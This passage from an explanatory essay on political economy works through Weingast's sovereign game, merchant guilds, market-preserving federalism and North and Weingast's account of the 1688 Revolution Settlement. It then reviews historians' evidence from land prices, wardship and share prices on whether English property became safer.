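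English royal borrowing is consistent with this. Dorn, in *From credit to debt*, writes that for centuries it was only a short-term way to cover uneven spending, especially on war, partly because the Church banned usury. The seventeenth-century Stuart kings did not build even short-term credit relationships with lenders, and mostly obtained loans by threat. North and Weingast argue that political institutions should therefore complement reputation by restraining the ruler in crises when he no longer cares enough about his future credit.

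## Limits on the state that subjects enforce together

A ruler needs soldiers, judges and tax collectors to obey him and much of the population to tolerate him. If enough of them withdraw their support at once, he loses his office. This threat is more immediate than a boycott by investors, which threatens his future income and so matters little to a ruler who may not survive the year. But it is hard for subjects to act together, especially when the ruler has robbed only some of them.

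### A sovereign and two groups

Weingast analysed this difficulty with a small game in his 1995 article, and more fully in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997). A sovereign rules two groups of citizens and needs the support of at least one. He decides whether to violate a group's rights, for example by confiscating its property. Each group then decides whether to challenge him or acquiesce, without knowing what the other will do. If both challenge him, he falls and the targeted group keeps its property. If only one does, he survives with the other's support.

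Suppose that holding office is worth 1 to S and that each group has 4 when its rights are secure. Confiscation takes 3 from the victims but gives S only 2, because the rest is lost in the transfer. A group that challenges S loses 1, whether or not the challenge succeeds.

| What happens | S | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| S respects everyone's rights | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| S robs A, both acquiesce | 3 | 1 | 4 |
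| S robs A, only A challenges | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| S robs A, only B challenges | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| S robs A, both challenge | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Once S has robbed A, B gets 4 by staying out and 3 by challenging, whatever A does. B therefore stays out, even if it does not dislike A or favour S, although its help could save A's property. A expects this and gives in, because challenging alone would leave it with 0 instead of 1. S expects both responses, so he robs A and ends up with 3, although the two groups together could have removed him.

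Robbing both groups would be riskier for S. Each group would then have 3 if both challenged him, 1 if neither did, and 0 if it challenged alone. Each would want to challenge if it expected the other to, so a joint challenge could happen even if the game were played only once. S avoids this risk by dividing his subjects and robbing only some of them.

### Why B might help A

If the game repeats, B has to consider who will help it when its own turn comes. Suppose the groups defend each other until one of them fails to, after which neither ever helps the other again and S robs one of them in every period. Let p be the chance each time that he picks B, and d be B's discount factor. Helping A costs B 1 now. Refusing costs B an average of 3p in every later period, so B helps if

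3pd/(1 − d) ≥ 1.

B helps if p is at least 1/27 (a little under 4 per cent) when d is 0.9, or at least 1/3 when d is 0.5.

This condition depends on the subjects' patience but not on the sovereign's. If he expects B to help A, he gets 0 by robbing A and 1 by leaving it alone, so he leaves it alone even if he cares nothing about next year. This kind of limit can therefore hold in a desperate war, when a ruler stops caring about his reputation. But war may also make the subjects less patient, and people who fear an invading army may not want to depose the ruler who commands their own army.

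If B is certain that S will never turn on it, p is zero, and B has no selfish reason to help, however patient it is. Christian merchants in medieval England, for example, probably did not see the king's seizures from Jewish lenders as a threat to themselves. S can also pay B to stay out. If he makes B a single payment of 1 out of what he takes from A, B gains 2 rather than 1 by staying out. With d at 0.9, B then helps only if p is over 7 per cent. S still has 2 left, more than the 1 he gets by respecting everyone's rights.

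Repetition makes mutual defence possible but does not guarantee it. If neither group expects help, S can rob A in every period, and neither group can do better by changing its behaviour alone. The same people with the same payoffs can therefore end up with secure property or permanent exploitation, depending on what they expect of each other. Weingast thinks citizens will find it hard to solve this problem without a central device, because their situations differ.

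Cason and Mui (2015), in *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, found that communication helped deter leaders from trying to divide and conquer their subordinates in a repeated game. It helped whether each player was an individual or a group, and the two versions had similar rates of resistance and of attempts to divide. A call for help from the victims reveals little, since they would want help in any case. A promise to join them from subordinates who were not targeted is probably more informative, but such a promise is much easier to keep in a laboratory than when it means facing a king's soldiers.

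### What a constitution adds

A and B can defend each other only if they agree on when to do so. Suppose S imposes a new harbour tax. The members of A, who own the ships, call it theft, but B considers it an ordinary tax and does not resist. S keeps the money, and A concludes that B has let it down. A constitution can prevent this by listing in advance the acts that both groups should resist. It works as a *focal point*, a solution that people choose because each expects the others to choose it, much as two friends who lose each other in a strange city might both go to the main station.

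A rule that serves this purpose has to be easy to check. Foreseeability was better than Locke's test of consent for judging whether a tax would discourage investment, but consent works better for deciding when to resist. Anyone can find out whether a parliament voted for a tax, whereas people could argue for years about whether an owner should have seen it coming. The Revolution Settlement in England adopted the test of consent when it forbade the Crown to tax without Parliament.

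The shared standard can also come from religion. *Missing Discussions* (2024) models citizens who try to coordinate against a ruler's policies, some of which fall under divine law. Such a law may set a 10 per cent tax on certain goods without fully specifying how the ruler may spend the money. Citizens would then all recognise a 20 per cent tax as a violation, but they would have no common standard for judging whether he may spend lawful revenue on a palace. The paper compares this arrangement with one that adds institutional constraints on the ruler. It argues that Islamic political thought probably did not develop the idea of such constraints, even in theory.

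A ruler may have his own reasons to accept limits. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, considers a leader who needs supporters to win power and promises to reward them afterwards. Once he has won, he is tempted to break this promise, and people who foresee this won't fight for him. He can recruit more supporters by organising them into a court that could depose him if he cheated any of them. The court protects his supporters, but he may still be free to seize everyone else's property.

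A ruler's supporters also need him. Ertürk (2019), in *Elite Collective Agency and the State*, points out that elites have to deter the state from abusing its power while relying on it to discipline defectors among them. If they weaken the ruler too much, he can't punish a member who breaks ranks, and they may lose the unity that let them restrain him.

### Merchants who leave together

Foreign merchants usually can't depose a ruler, but they can stop visiting his city. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) used this to explain the medieval merchant guild, an association of traders that could organise a boycott. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, describe the problem as getting protection for people, property and contracts from rulers who were not subject to the rule of law.

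To see why the merchants need a guild, suppose that a hundred of them visit a city every year and each pays its ruler 1 in tax. The ruler could gain an extra 12 this year by seizing one merchant's cargo. With a discount factor of 0.9, that merchant's future taxes are worth only 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 to the ruler today. He therefore gains from the seizure if only the victim stays away afterwards, but loses future taxes worth 900 if all hundred do.

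Each merchant has a strong incentive to break the boycott. Goods become scarce in the city, so anyone who goes back can sell at high prices, and the ruler will offer him generous terms. The merchant can trust these terms for a while, because the ruler badly needs the few traders he has left. The guild therefore has to punish members who return too early, for instance by excluding them from its trade elsewhere.

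Even if every merchant joined a boycott, the ruler would profit by seizing more than 75 cargoes at once, because he gains 12 from each cargo and loses 900 in future taxes. A guild therefore protects its members better when he wants to rob a few of them than when he is ready to take everything and give up the trade. Merchants could reduce this risk by never having more than 75 cargoes in port. A guild can also misuse its power to boycott by threatening to close the port unless the ruler grants its members a monopoly.

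### Law that ordinary people enforce

Hadfield and Weingast extend this reasoning to law in general. They complain that most social science takes law for granted. Some writers assume a government that already has effective control of force, which is no help to a country without such a government. Others assume that people like fairness or obedience to rules, but don't explain where those preferences come from.

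In one model, ordinary people punish wrongdoers by refusing to cooperate with them or by damaging their reputations, and a single institution decides which conduct deserves punishment. Suppose a baker sells loaves that have lost weight as they dried. Some customers call this fraud and go elsewhere, but enough of them think it is normal to keep him in business. If the town council then rules that loaves must be full weight when sold, all the customers know when to leave and know that the others know it too, so the baker has to comply even if the council has no police.

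In the model of the Champagne fairs, the judge mainly told traders which of them had failed to pay, whereas this institution mainly tells people what counts as wrong. It can also change its rules, and if the council later raises the required weight, the customers enforce the new rule. Hadfield and Weingast think such an arrangement has the power of law because it can change behaviour deliberately.

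They predict that people will keep enforcing the rules only if the institution has certain "legal attributes", including stability, openness, universality and clarity. The sovereign game helps to explain why, since people can't act together if they read the rules differently or if the rules change every week. Universality affects whether they want to act, because B has little reason to help enforce rules that protect only A.

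An institution that relies on the public to punish offenders has to offer the public something in return. This gives it a practical reason to be fair, but only to people whose help it needs. Landowners could run an orderly and predictable legal system among themselves while treating their labourers as property, as long as they didn't need the labourers' cooperation to control them.

### Federalism and the option to move

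People who can't organise resistance may still be able to leave. In *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, Weingast argued that federalism was fundamental to protecting markets in England and the United States. Weingast (2007), in *Second Generation Fiscal Federalism*, gives five conditions for the kind of federalism that he thinks does this, which he calls *market-preserving federalism*:

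1. **Hierarchy.** The country has several levels of government, each with a defined scope of authority.
2. **Regional autonomy.** Regional governments have the main responsibility for regulating the local economy and providing local public services.
3. **Common market.** The national government makes sure that goods, workers and capital can cross regional borders.
4. **Hard budget constraints.** Governments must live within their means and can't count on a rescue.
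5. **Institutionalised authority.** The division of powers is firmly established, so the national government can't change it whenever it likes.

When all five conditions hold, a region that seizes investments or sells monopolies loses workers and capital to its neighbours, along with the taxes they would have paid. Without regional autonomy, the regions can't offer different terms and people have little reason to move. Weingast gives Mexico in much of the late twentieth century and Russia under Putin as examples. Without a common market, a regional government can act like a national government within its own borders and prey on people who have nowhere else to go. Soft budgets also weaken competition, because a region that drives business away can ask the central government to cover the loss.

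The common market and institutionalised authority are hard to combine because the national government has to be strong enough to remove a region's trade barriers but must not use that strength to take over the region's other powers. This is Weingast's original dilemma, with regional governments in the place of property owners.

Competition also protects the mill less than it protects movable wealth. The investor can choose the region with the best record before building, but he can't move the mill across the border afterward. Competition may even make the ruler's promise less believable, because a lower tax gives the ruler less to lose by breaking it. If competition forces him to cut the tax in the repeated mill example from 3 to 1, the minimum discount factor at which he would keep his promise rises from 0.8125 to 0.9375.

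Jonathan Rodden and Susan Rose-Ackerman objected more broadly in 1997 that local governments may also prey on markets. Ballotpedia's *Market preserving federalism* quotes their conclusion that where Weingast's predictions fail, more decentralisation "may reduce rather than increase efficiency". A governor who depends on a few local landowners, for example, may protect them from competition even if the region grows poorer. Weingast can reply that his prediction applies only to federations that meet all five conditions, but the objection still matters to a reformer who can achieve only two or three. Giving a region more power while it can still close its borders could leave its citizens worse off.

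The historical record doesn't settle the dispute. Weingast observes that for almost all of the last three centuries, the richest nation has been federal, citing the Dutch Republic, England and the United States. But he counts England as federal in practice, as he does modern China. Argentina, Brazil and Mexico also have federal systems and have done much worse. His conditions offer a reasonable explanation of the difference, but with five conditions and some freedom in judging which countries meet them, it is fairly easy to fit the theory to countries whose economic results are already known.

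The governments that run a federation can also undermine it. Bednar, Eskridge and Ferejohn (1999), in *A Political Theory of Federalism*, argue that both levels are tempted to cheat. The national government wants more power and wants the provinces to pay for its programmes, while the provinces want to push costs onto their neighbours. Provinces that expect such cheating may refuse to join the federation.

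Bednar and colleagues doubt that an independent court is enough to keep both the centre and the provinces within their powers. A national court depends on other national institutions, so the provinces may suspect it of favouring the centre, while the centre would suspect a provincial court of favouring the provinces. They would restrain the centre by dividing its power among several *veto players*, people or bodies whose consent is needed to change a policy. This makes it harder for the centre to form and sustain a plan to invade the provinces' powers. Courts can then help to restrain the provinces. Bednar and colleagues think the United States has usually met both conditions, except around the Civil War, from perhaps 1840 to 1877. They suggest that this contributed to the durability of its federal system, but say they have not examined enough countries to show that the two conditions are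 sufficient.

Elections do not always help people restrain the central government, because it can use public money to divide them. Weingast describes a practice called "tragic brilliance", in which the ruling party pays for water, roads or schools only in places that vote for it. Voters who dislike the party may still support it because they can't afford to lose the money. Each town is then in the position of B, with something to gain by staying out while the government punishes its neighbours. Weingast thinks regions with their own revenue are less vulnerable to this.

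### What sustains the shared beliefs

In the sovereign game, a group that expects no help doesn't challenge the sovereign, and its inaction confirms what everyone expected. The belief that subjects will defend each other can also sustain itself, because a sovereign who shares it leaves them alone. This explains how a limit can last once people believe in it, but not how they come to believe in it. Hadfield and Weingast admit that they don't yet know how to build legal order where none exists. They see the rule of law as a combination of institutions, beliefs and behaviour, so a country that copies another's constitution copies only part of what makes it work.

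A sense of fairness might give people some of the missing motive to defend others' rights. Hadfield and Weingast cite experiments in which people punished bad behaviour even when doing so left them worse off. If the members of B value defending A's rights at more than 1, they will challenge S even if the game is played only once, as long as they expect A to challenge too. That would protect groups whose misfortunes pose no threat to anyone else. But people may care much less about the rights of a minority they despise, and such a minority's rights are often the ones that most need defending.

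Officials' beliefs also matter, because S can't empty a warehouse by himself. Hadfield and Weingast mention the economist Kaushik Basu's account of law as a focal point for the officials who enforce it. A bailiff who expects his colleagues to refuse an illegal order can refuse it at little risk. If he expects them to obey, he may lose his job or worse for refusing, and the warehouse will be emptied anyway. A sovereign who needed neither officials nor the support of either group could ignore all these beliefs.

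S can also try to weaken the beliefs while leaving the constitution as it is. If he appoints the judges who interpret it, they can declare his seizure lawful. Even if they don't convince A, they only have to create enough doubt to keep B from resisting, or to make A fear that B won't resist. Hobbes's problem of the missing judge therefore remains, since a rule can coordinate resistance only while people agree about whether the ruler has broken it.

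He could also confiscate in small steps. If he takes 0.5 from A, A would lose 1 by joining B in a challenge and save only 0.5. Six such seizures take as much from A as the original confiscation, yet none would justify resistance on its own. To stop him, both groups must treat a small violation as a sign of more to come, and each must trust the other to do the same.

A long period without violations is poor evidence that subjects would act together against one. The sovereign may have kept to the rules because he expected resistance, or because he had no need of money. People learn much more when a ruler breaks the rules and loses his throne, as James II did in England, because everyone then knows that the others were willing to act.

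## North and Weingast's account of England after 1688

James II lost his throne in the winter of 1688–89, after William of Orange landed in England with a Dutch army and part of James's army deserted. Parliament then gave the crown to William and his wife Mary, James's daughter. The constitutional and financial arrangements that followed are called the Revolution Settlement. North and Weingast argue that the settlement let the English government make promises that investors could believe, while leaving it strong enough to fight the most powerful state in Europe, which would mean that England escaped the dilemma.

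The argument covers most of a century:

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1603 | James I becomes the first Stuart king of England. He and his son, Charles I, are usually short of money. |
| 1641 | Parliament abolishes the Star Chamber, a powerful royal court. Civil war follows, and the victors behead Charles in 1649. |
| 1660 | After eleven years without a king, England restores the monarchy under Charles II. |
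| 1672 | Charles II stops paying many of his debts. |
| 1688 | William invades, and James II, Charles's brother and successor, flees to France. |

### How the Stuarts raised money

In 1603 people expected a king to "live on his own", which meant paying for the government out of his lands and customary dues. Parliament, which represented the wealthy, voted extra taxes mainly for wars. The king's own income was not enough. In 1617 the Crown received £450,000 and spent £486,000. It sold land to cover such deficits, but land had supplied about half its revenue at the start of the reign, so each sale made later deficits larger.

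Parliament could have covered the king's shortfall in revenue, but in return it wanted him to accept limits on his power. The Stuarts refused and looked for money they could raise without Parliament. North and Weingast acknowledge that Parliament made the problem worse by withholding funds, because a poorer king tried harder to take other people's property.

One method was the forced loan. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. When the year ended, he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. He then paid no interest for several years. In 1624 the Crown cut the rate to 8 per cent without asking the lenders, and it did not repay them until 1628. When Charles I demanded another forced loan in 1626, he imprisoned some of the leading refusers and prepared to send others abroad on military service.

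The lenders had expected cash within a year, but the City of London eventually received land instead. Townley (2013), in *Crowle 1630*, writes that Charles gave the City a number of royal manors in 1628 to settle two loans, presumably those of 1617 and 1625, both unpaid until then. One of the manors was Crowle in Lincolnshire, where the City's surveyor found a dilapidated manor house and mostly poor tenants.

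The Crown also sold monopolies in the form of patents. A patent was originally a reward for inventing a new process, but the Stuarts sold patents over existing trades, such as making soap and starch. North and Weingast consider this worse for investment than a 100 per cent tax on profits. A soap-maker who lost the right to trade would lose what he had spent on his vats as well as his future profits. The best targets were profitable trades whose members were not among the king's supporters. In the sovereign game, this corresponds to the ruler robbing A and leaving B alone. Parliament banned such patents in 1624, but the Crown found ways around it.

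James I also offered the hereditary title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to sell only a fixed number. He had raised £90,000 by 1614, but he then broke his promise and sold more, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220. The early buyers kept their titles, but these had lost about 80 per cent of their value. Purveyance, an older right, let royal agents take goods for public purposes at well below the market price. It was worth about £40,000 a year to the Crown in the 1620s.

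The case that looks most like plain theft came in 1640, when, according to North and Weingast, the government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had left in the Tower of London for safety, bankrupting many of them. The Venetian ambassador described something milder in a dispatch that July, published in British History Online's *Venice* (1924). He reported that the king had decided to take a third of the silver merchants had brought to the Mint. The king would pay 8 per cent interest, pledge his customs revenue as security and repay the money within six months, though the ambassador added that people did not believe this. If £130,000 was the total, a third would be about £43,000. Hodgson (2016), in *1688 and all that*, instead writes that Charles took £200,000 in 1638.

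By the ambassador's account, this was another forced loan, so North and Weingast may have overstated their most dramatic example. But the owners had not agreed to lend, and they warned that merchants in Spain would stop sending silver to England.

### A king who controlled the judges

These methods depended on the *royal prerogative*, the powers the Crown could use without Parliament's consent. The king could issue rules by proclamation, suspend laws and exempt particular people from them, often for a fee. The ordinary courts, which applied the common law built up from earlier judgments, often ruled against him, but he paid their judges and could dismiss them. James I dismissed Chief Justice Coke in 1616 for ruling against the Crown, and Charles I dismissed Chief Justice Crew about ten years later.

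If the ordinary courts still ruled against the king, he could take the dispute to the Star Chamber, which had the final say on the prerogative and could reverse some judgments against the Crown. Gardiner's *History of England, Vol. VII* covers its proceedings against Chambers, a merchant, at a time when merchants were resisting customs duties. An owner could therefore have the law on his side and still lose his property, much as Hobbes thought a subject must in a dispute with the sovereign.

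### Why abolishing the Star Chamber was not enough

Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, before the civil war began. It also passed a law requiring regular parliaments, and the ban on monopolies now took effect. North and Weingast think the king's opponents would probably have failed if he, like the kings of France and Spain, had had a standing army to put down the first uprising.

The restored monarchy of 1660 had lost the Star Chamber, but the later Stuarts found other ways to escape control. Quinn, an economic historian at Texas Christian University, describes how by 1671 Charles II had committed all his income to regular expenses and interest, and Parliament would not give him more. He secretly agreed to join Louis XIV of France in a war against the Dutch in return for cash, and in 1672 he stopped paying many of his debts to free money for the war. The default, known as the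 Stop of the Exchequer, affected more than £1 million, and Charles arranged for a few bankers to take the loss. When the war went badly, he made peace with Parliament and kept his throne.

The Crown next tried to control who sat in Parliament. It issued new charters to towns, which let it take the vote away from many of its opponents. The rechartered towns elected 104 members in the mid-1680s, and only one was a Whig. The Whigs were the party that had tried to keep James, a Catholic, from becoming king, while the Tories had opposed excluding him. North and Weingast think few checks on the Crown would have remained if this plan had succeeded.

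James then turned on the Tories. He expanded the army, promoted Catholic officers and threatened the privileged position of the Church of England. Whigs who feared for Parliament and Tories who feared for the Church now had a reason to act together. In the terms of the sovereign game, James had lost the support of both groups. Unlike his father, he had a standing army, but it was of little use to him once part of it deserted.

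North and Weingast conclude from this history that Parliament could not secure property just by taking away the powers that one king had abused. The next king would still need money and would look for other powers to abuse.

### What North and Weingast think changed

In their account, the Revolution Settlement gave Parliament a permanent part in governing and changed who controlled the main decisions that affected property:

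| Decision | Under the Stuarts | After the revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | The king often collected duties without Parliament's consent | Only Parliament could authorise new taxes |
| Spending | The king had wide discretion | Parliament could veto spending and audit the accounts |
| Rules | The king could make, suspend and waive them | The common law limited the prerogative |
| Judges | The king could dismiss them | Only a criminal conviction or a vote of both houses could remove them |

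The changes happened at different times. Quinn writes that Parliament built up its financial powers during the 1690s, when it stopped granting the monarch taxes for life and began to specify how he could spend new revenue. North and Weingast also count the abolition of the prerogative courts among the changes, although they date the end of the Star Chamber, one of these courts, to 1641.

The new arrangement still let the government act in an emergency, for example by changing the terms of a loan if a war made it necessary. But the king now needed Parliament's consent, and the wealthy people whom Parliament represented would agree only if the change was in their interest too.

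### Why the king kept to the terms

North and Weingast give two reasons why the settlement was self-enforcing. Parliament could credibly threaten to remove a king who broke the terms, and it gave a king who kept them enough money to govern.

The threat to remove the king was credible because the English had already removed Charles I and then James II. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 helped by setting out the kinds of conduct that would justify removing another, so it could serve as a focal point for resistance.

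Quinn explains that the threat had been weaker before because Charles II had tried to escape Parliament's control, failed and simply gone back to his earlier position. James might have inferred that he had little to lose by trying the same thing.

We can see the effect with some invented numbers. Suppose a king values a limited crown at 10 and an absolute one at 16. If he would keep the limited crown after a failed attempt at absolute power, any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. If he would be left with nothing, the attempt is worth 16 times the chance of success, so he will try only if that chance is above 10/16, or 62.5 per cent.

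If Parliament provides enough revenue to make the limited crown worth 14, the king needs a chance of success above 14/16, or 87.5 per cent, before he will risk it. This revenue therefore makes the threat more effective. It also removes much of the reason for earlier confiscations, which was that the king could not pay his bills.

This was especially important in wartime, when concern for reputation is least likely to restrain a ruler. William wanted to fight France, and Parliament would pay for the war if he accepted its terms, so he had a reason to keep his promises even though war had driven earlier kings to break theirs. Parliament also had a reason to keep its side of the bargain, because a French victory might have restored James to the throne.

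If Parliament had granted the king a large income for life, he would have needed Parliament less. James might have gained that independence from a Parliament full of his supporters. The bargain worked better because William and his successors had to keep returning to Parliament for money.

### Why Parliament did not behave like the king

A Parliament that could control the king might have started confiscating property itself. North and Weingast take this possibility seriously because they think Parliament's motives "were no more lofty than those of the Crown". They give several reasons why it did not happen.

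Under the new procedure, only the Crown could propose spending, only the Commons could grant the money, and the Lords had to assent. A merchant who wanted a monopoly now needed the cooperation of the Crown, Parliament and the courts, whereas the king's favour had once been enough. Members of Parliament also had different interests, which made it harder to win enough of them over.

The protection this gives depends on how far the veto players disagree. If three bodies each had an independent one-in-two chance of approving a confiscation, it would pass one time in eight, but if all three wanted the same thing, it would pass as easily as if there were only one. Quinn likewise writes that vetoes reduce the chance of a policy change if the king and the two houses have different interests. He adds that the king and Parliament could still seize property or default on debts when they acted together.

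North and Weingast's next reason is that nobody had the staff to interfere on a large scale. In 1641, the king's opponents had dismantled the central administration that enforced royal regulations. Many interests would have opposed even a small replacement, because whoever controlled it could expand it later.

This argument is hard to reconcile with the clear evidence Hodgson finds that the state's administration and taxes grew soon after 1689, under the pressure of war. The new officials may have been better suited to collecting taxes than to running other people's businesses, in which case part of the argument would still hold. But a state that can tax effectively already has much of what it needs to confiscate, so the lack of an administration can't have restrained Parliament for long.

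Party interests also mattered. The leading Whigs drew their support from commercial groups that opposed government interference in their business. This support explains why the Whigs left merchants alone, but it offers less protection to people outside the coalition. *Institutions and Economic Growth in Historical Perspective*, a survey of the historical evidence, concludes that parliaments representing the wealthy have not always been good for growth.

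Finally, North and Weingast argue that independent courts constrained Parliament. If Parliament had tried to regulate markets as the Stuarts had, it would have come into conflict with the common law courts. The courts also made the government's promises more believable by limiting its ability to break them. But on North and Weingast's own account, the two houses together could remove a judge, so judges were much more independent of the king than of Parliament. They could stop officials from acting without legal authority, but Parliament could grant that authority by passing a law.

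### What North and Weingast concede

North and Weingast say that their account contains strong elements of "Whig" history, which treats the past as progress towards present liberties. They tell the story through the problems the winners of 1688 wanted to solve, and describe the period before the revolution without trying to explain it. They also say little about religion, although it was the immediate cause of many of the events. This omission is substantial because many of the Tories who abandoned James were worried about their Church, so a threat to property may not have been enough to unite the country against him.

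They also admit that the balance did not last. The settlement's designers worried much more about restraining the Crown than about protecting it from Parliament. As the Crown lost power in the later eighteenth century, Parliament lost one of its main checks. North and Weingast say the system had balanced power successfully for "well over sixty years". But Hodgson dates the acceleration in economic growth to after about 1760, when that balance was already weakening. The safety of property during the Industrial Revolution must have depended less on the king's veto and more on the courts, the parties or settled habits.

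North and Weingast also consider what might have happened if the Stuarts had won. Because the common law was already old and the economy was fairly robust, they can't rule out that England would eventually have forced its kings to govern responsibly anyway. But they argue that government borrowing changed so much and so quickly after 1688 that the new constitution must have caused the change, and that England would otherwise have succeeded more slowly and probably less decisively.

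### The claims that historians attack

Historians dispute North and Weingast's claim that property was insecure before 1688. Hodgson argues that wealthy English people had well-established property rights from the thirteenth century, and that royal seizures and defaults were less frequent than in much of continental Europe. The forced loans don't settle the dispute. Even rare seizures can deter investors, as the mill example showed, so we also need to know whether people invested less because they feared the king.

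Scholars also dispute whether the Revolution Settlement bound the Crown with new rules. In *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, Pincus and Robinson (2011) agree that 1688 was a turning point but argue that the settlement itself created very few new legal rules. They credit the party governments that followed, in which Whigs pursued a programme of economic modernisation. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) responds to critics who say that the most important reforms came gradually before the revolution. It defends the importance of 1688 by pointing to different reforms from North and Weingast's.

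Finally, North and Weingast argue that lenders' behaviour proves the constitution worked, because people would not have lent the government far more money at falling interest rates unless they had come to trust it. They treat this trust as part of a wider commitment to private property. The historian Anne Murphy, whom Pincus and Robinson quote, denies that the new government's financial promises were any more credible than those of the Stuarts. Quinn accepts that the government became more credible as a borrower, but considers it an open question whether other property became safer. A Parliament full of people who had lent to the government would have good reason to repay those loans, even if it was willing to take other people's property.

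## Was private property safer after 1688?

If people in Stuart England feared confiscation, they would have paid less for property the Crown might take, and its price should have risen once the Revolution Settlement removed the danger. This tests the security of private property, not the government's reliability as a borrower.

### What land prices show

In *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth* (1996), the economist Gregory Clark tested whether property became safer after 1688 by looking for a fall in returns on property. Suppose a field earns £10 a year in rent and buyers want a 5 per cent return on a safe asset. If they consider the field safe, they will pay £200. If they think the Crown has a 1 per cent chance of taking it each year, they will want a 6 per cent return and pay only about £167. Removing that danger would raise the price by a fifth and bring the return back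 down to 5 per cent.

*Property Rights* (2016), a chapter of the book *Marketing Sovereign Promises*, summarises Clark's study of the returns on a large sample of assets owned by charities between 1540 and 1837. The assets included land, houses, tithes, private bonds and rent charges, which are fixed yearly payments secured on land. Clark compared the returns with political events and found no connection in the seventeenth century. He concluded that English property was secure by 1600 at the latest, and that for most private investors "nothing special happened in 1688".

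Land prices do respond to serious danger. Clark found that insecurity lowered the price of the royal estates that Parliament sold in 1650, after beheading Charles I. Buyers presumably feared that a restored king would want them back. Clark's later chapter *Institutions* gives a more extreme case from Zele, near Ghent, where land lost over 80 per cent of its value between the 1550s and the 1580s, during the Dutch revolt. War also ruins harvests, so insecurity did not cause all of that fall. But English buyers under the Stuarts clearly did not think they faced nearly as much danger.

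A smaller improvement would be harder to detect, because the return on safe assets was changing too. Quinn studied a London banker's loans before and after the revolution and found that private interest rates seem to have risen. According to Pincus and Robinson, he attributes this to government borrowing. If heavy war borrowing had raised the safe return from 5 to 6 per cent just as the 1 per cent risk disappeared, the field would still have sold for £167 and Clark would have found no change. But the two effects are unlikely to have cancelled out for long, and Clark's returns on land stayed stable until 1749.

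### Whose losses the average leaves out

The more serious problem is that the Stuarts mostly took from merchants and lenders. The king's seizure of silver at the Mint gave a landowner no reason to sell his field cheaply. Even an average return across every kind of property might not reveal such seizures. If 2 per cent of the country's wealth ran a 10 per cent risk of seizure each year and the rest ran none, the average return would rise by only 0.2 percentage points. That rise would be hard to detect among ordinary price movements, but the owners at risk would have a strong reason to stop investing. The average also cannot include mills and other projects that investors never built because they feared confiscation.

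Bottomley (2023), in *Institutional Change and Property Rights before the Industrial Revolution*, doubts that charity land is typical even of other land, because taking land from charities was usually too unpopular to be worthwhile. For example, Sir John Townsend paid the Crown £8,000 for a patent that he used to extort fines from hospitals, on the pretext that they were concealing royal land. Parliament vilified him, and he lost the patent at the end of James I's reign. Bottomley also cites Christopher Clay's 1974 study of private land sales between 1650 and 1814. That study did find that prices rose relative to income, but a rise over such a long period could have many causes.

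Land owned by a charity also never passed to an heir, so charities avoided the charges that the Crown imposed on inheritance. The heaviest was *wardship*. If a landowner who held land by "knight-service", a tenure that originally required military service, died before his heir came of age, the Crown could take custody of the child and at least a third of the estate. It usually sold both to a third party, who could also choose whom the child married. Many guardians stripped the estates. In 1600 a ward sued his stepfather for cutting down £2,500 worth of wood and won £13.

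Landowners had once avoided wardship by leaving their land to trusts. Henry VIII asked Parliament to restrict this practice, and when the Commons refused, he put pressure on the judges hearing a case about the estate of Lord Dacre. The judges apparently split five to five until the Lord Chancellor counted one of them, who had spoken too quietly to be heard, as siding with the king. The ruling meant that wills disposing of land held in trust had never been valid, which put the title to almost every estate in doubt. Henry used the resulting panic to get his law passed in 1540.

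Wardship then spread. Bottomley estimates that it affected about one in nine inheritances among the landed classes in the generation before the new law and about one in four between 1611 and 1641. The Court of Wards, which administered it, could also refuse to accept a jury's verdict. In 1638 a jury in Westmorland twice found that a dead man's land was not liable. Each time the court ordered two jurors to London to explain themselves. It finally told its officers to obtain the verdict it wanted "without hearing of any evidence at all to the contrary", and on the third attempt they did.

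Buyers paid less for land that carried this risk. Under Mary I (1553–1558), the Crown sold some land subject to wardship and some free of it. Rural land free of wardship fetched 26.0 times its annual income on average, compared with 23.9 times for land subject to it. Bottomley puts the discount at 10 per cent.

This is good evidence that Clark dated secure property too early, since wardship was most common just before the Civil War. But it gives little support to North and Weingast's date, because one of the worst threats to landed property had disappeared a generation before William invaded. Parliament abolished the Court of Wards in 1646 and confirmed the abolition in 1660, when it gave the Crown an excise tax in exchange.

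*Property Rights* suggests a reasonable way to reconcile the evidence. It argues that the common law courts had protected most domestic property fairly well since the thirteenth century, so we should not expect a general improvement in 1688. The chapter treats the revolution as a turning point for two kinds of rights, those in foreign trade and those to develop land. Before then, royal councils had long competed with the ordinary courts to hear disputes over foreign trade, and people who wanted to develop land could seek permission from either courtiers or members of Parliament.

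The draining of the Bedford Level, 95,000 acres of marsh in eastern England, shows why development rights were risky under the Stuarts. In 1631 Charles I agreed to exempt the drained land from wardship, and he was to receive 12,000 acres of it. He changed his mind in 1636, when his lawyers told him the terms would cost him revenue. The Crown then stripped the investors of their titles, claiming that they had not drained the land properly, although earlier rulings had found that they had. The investors had already spent their money, so they were in the same position as the owner of the finished mill.

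### What investors thought independent judges were worth

Share prices give evidence about some of the people whom land prices leave out. In *The Value of Judicial Independence*, Klerman and Mahoney (2005) used them to test whether investors valued judges whom the king could not dismiss. Judges gained this protection after 1689. A committee deleted it from the Bill of Rights, and William III and his allies blocked two attempts to pass it separately in 1692. William appointed judges to serve "during good behaviour", but he kept the right to resume dismissing them at will.

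On 11 March 1701 the House of Commons unexpectedly added secure tenure for judges to the Act of Settlement, a bill about the succession that William badly wanted. In the 2003 draft of their study, Klerman and Mahoney averaged the share prices of the Bank of England, two East India companies and the Royal African Company, and compared returns over the three days around the vote with the average over the preceding months. The shares rose about 9 per cent more than expected. They fell by a similar amount around 10 May, when the king's allies tried to remove the provision.

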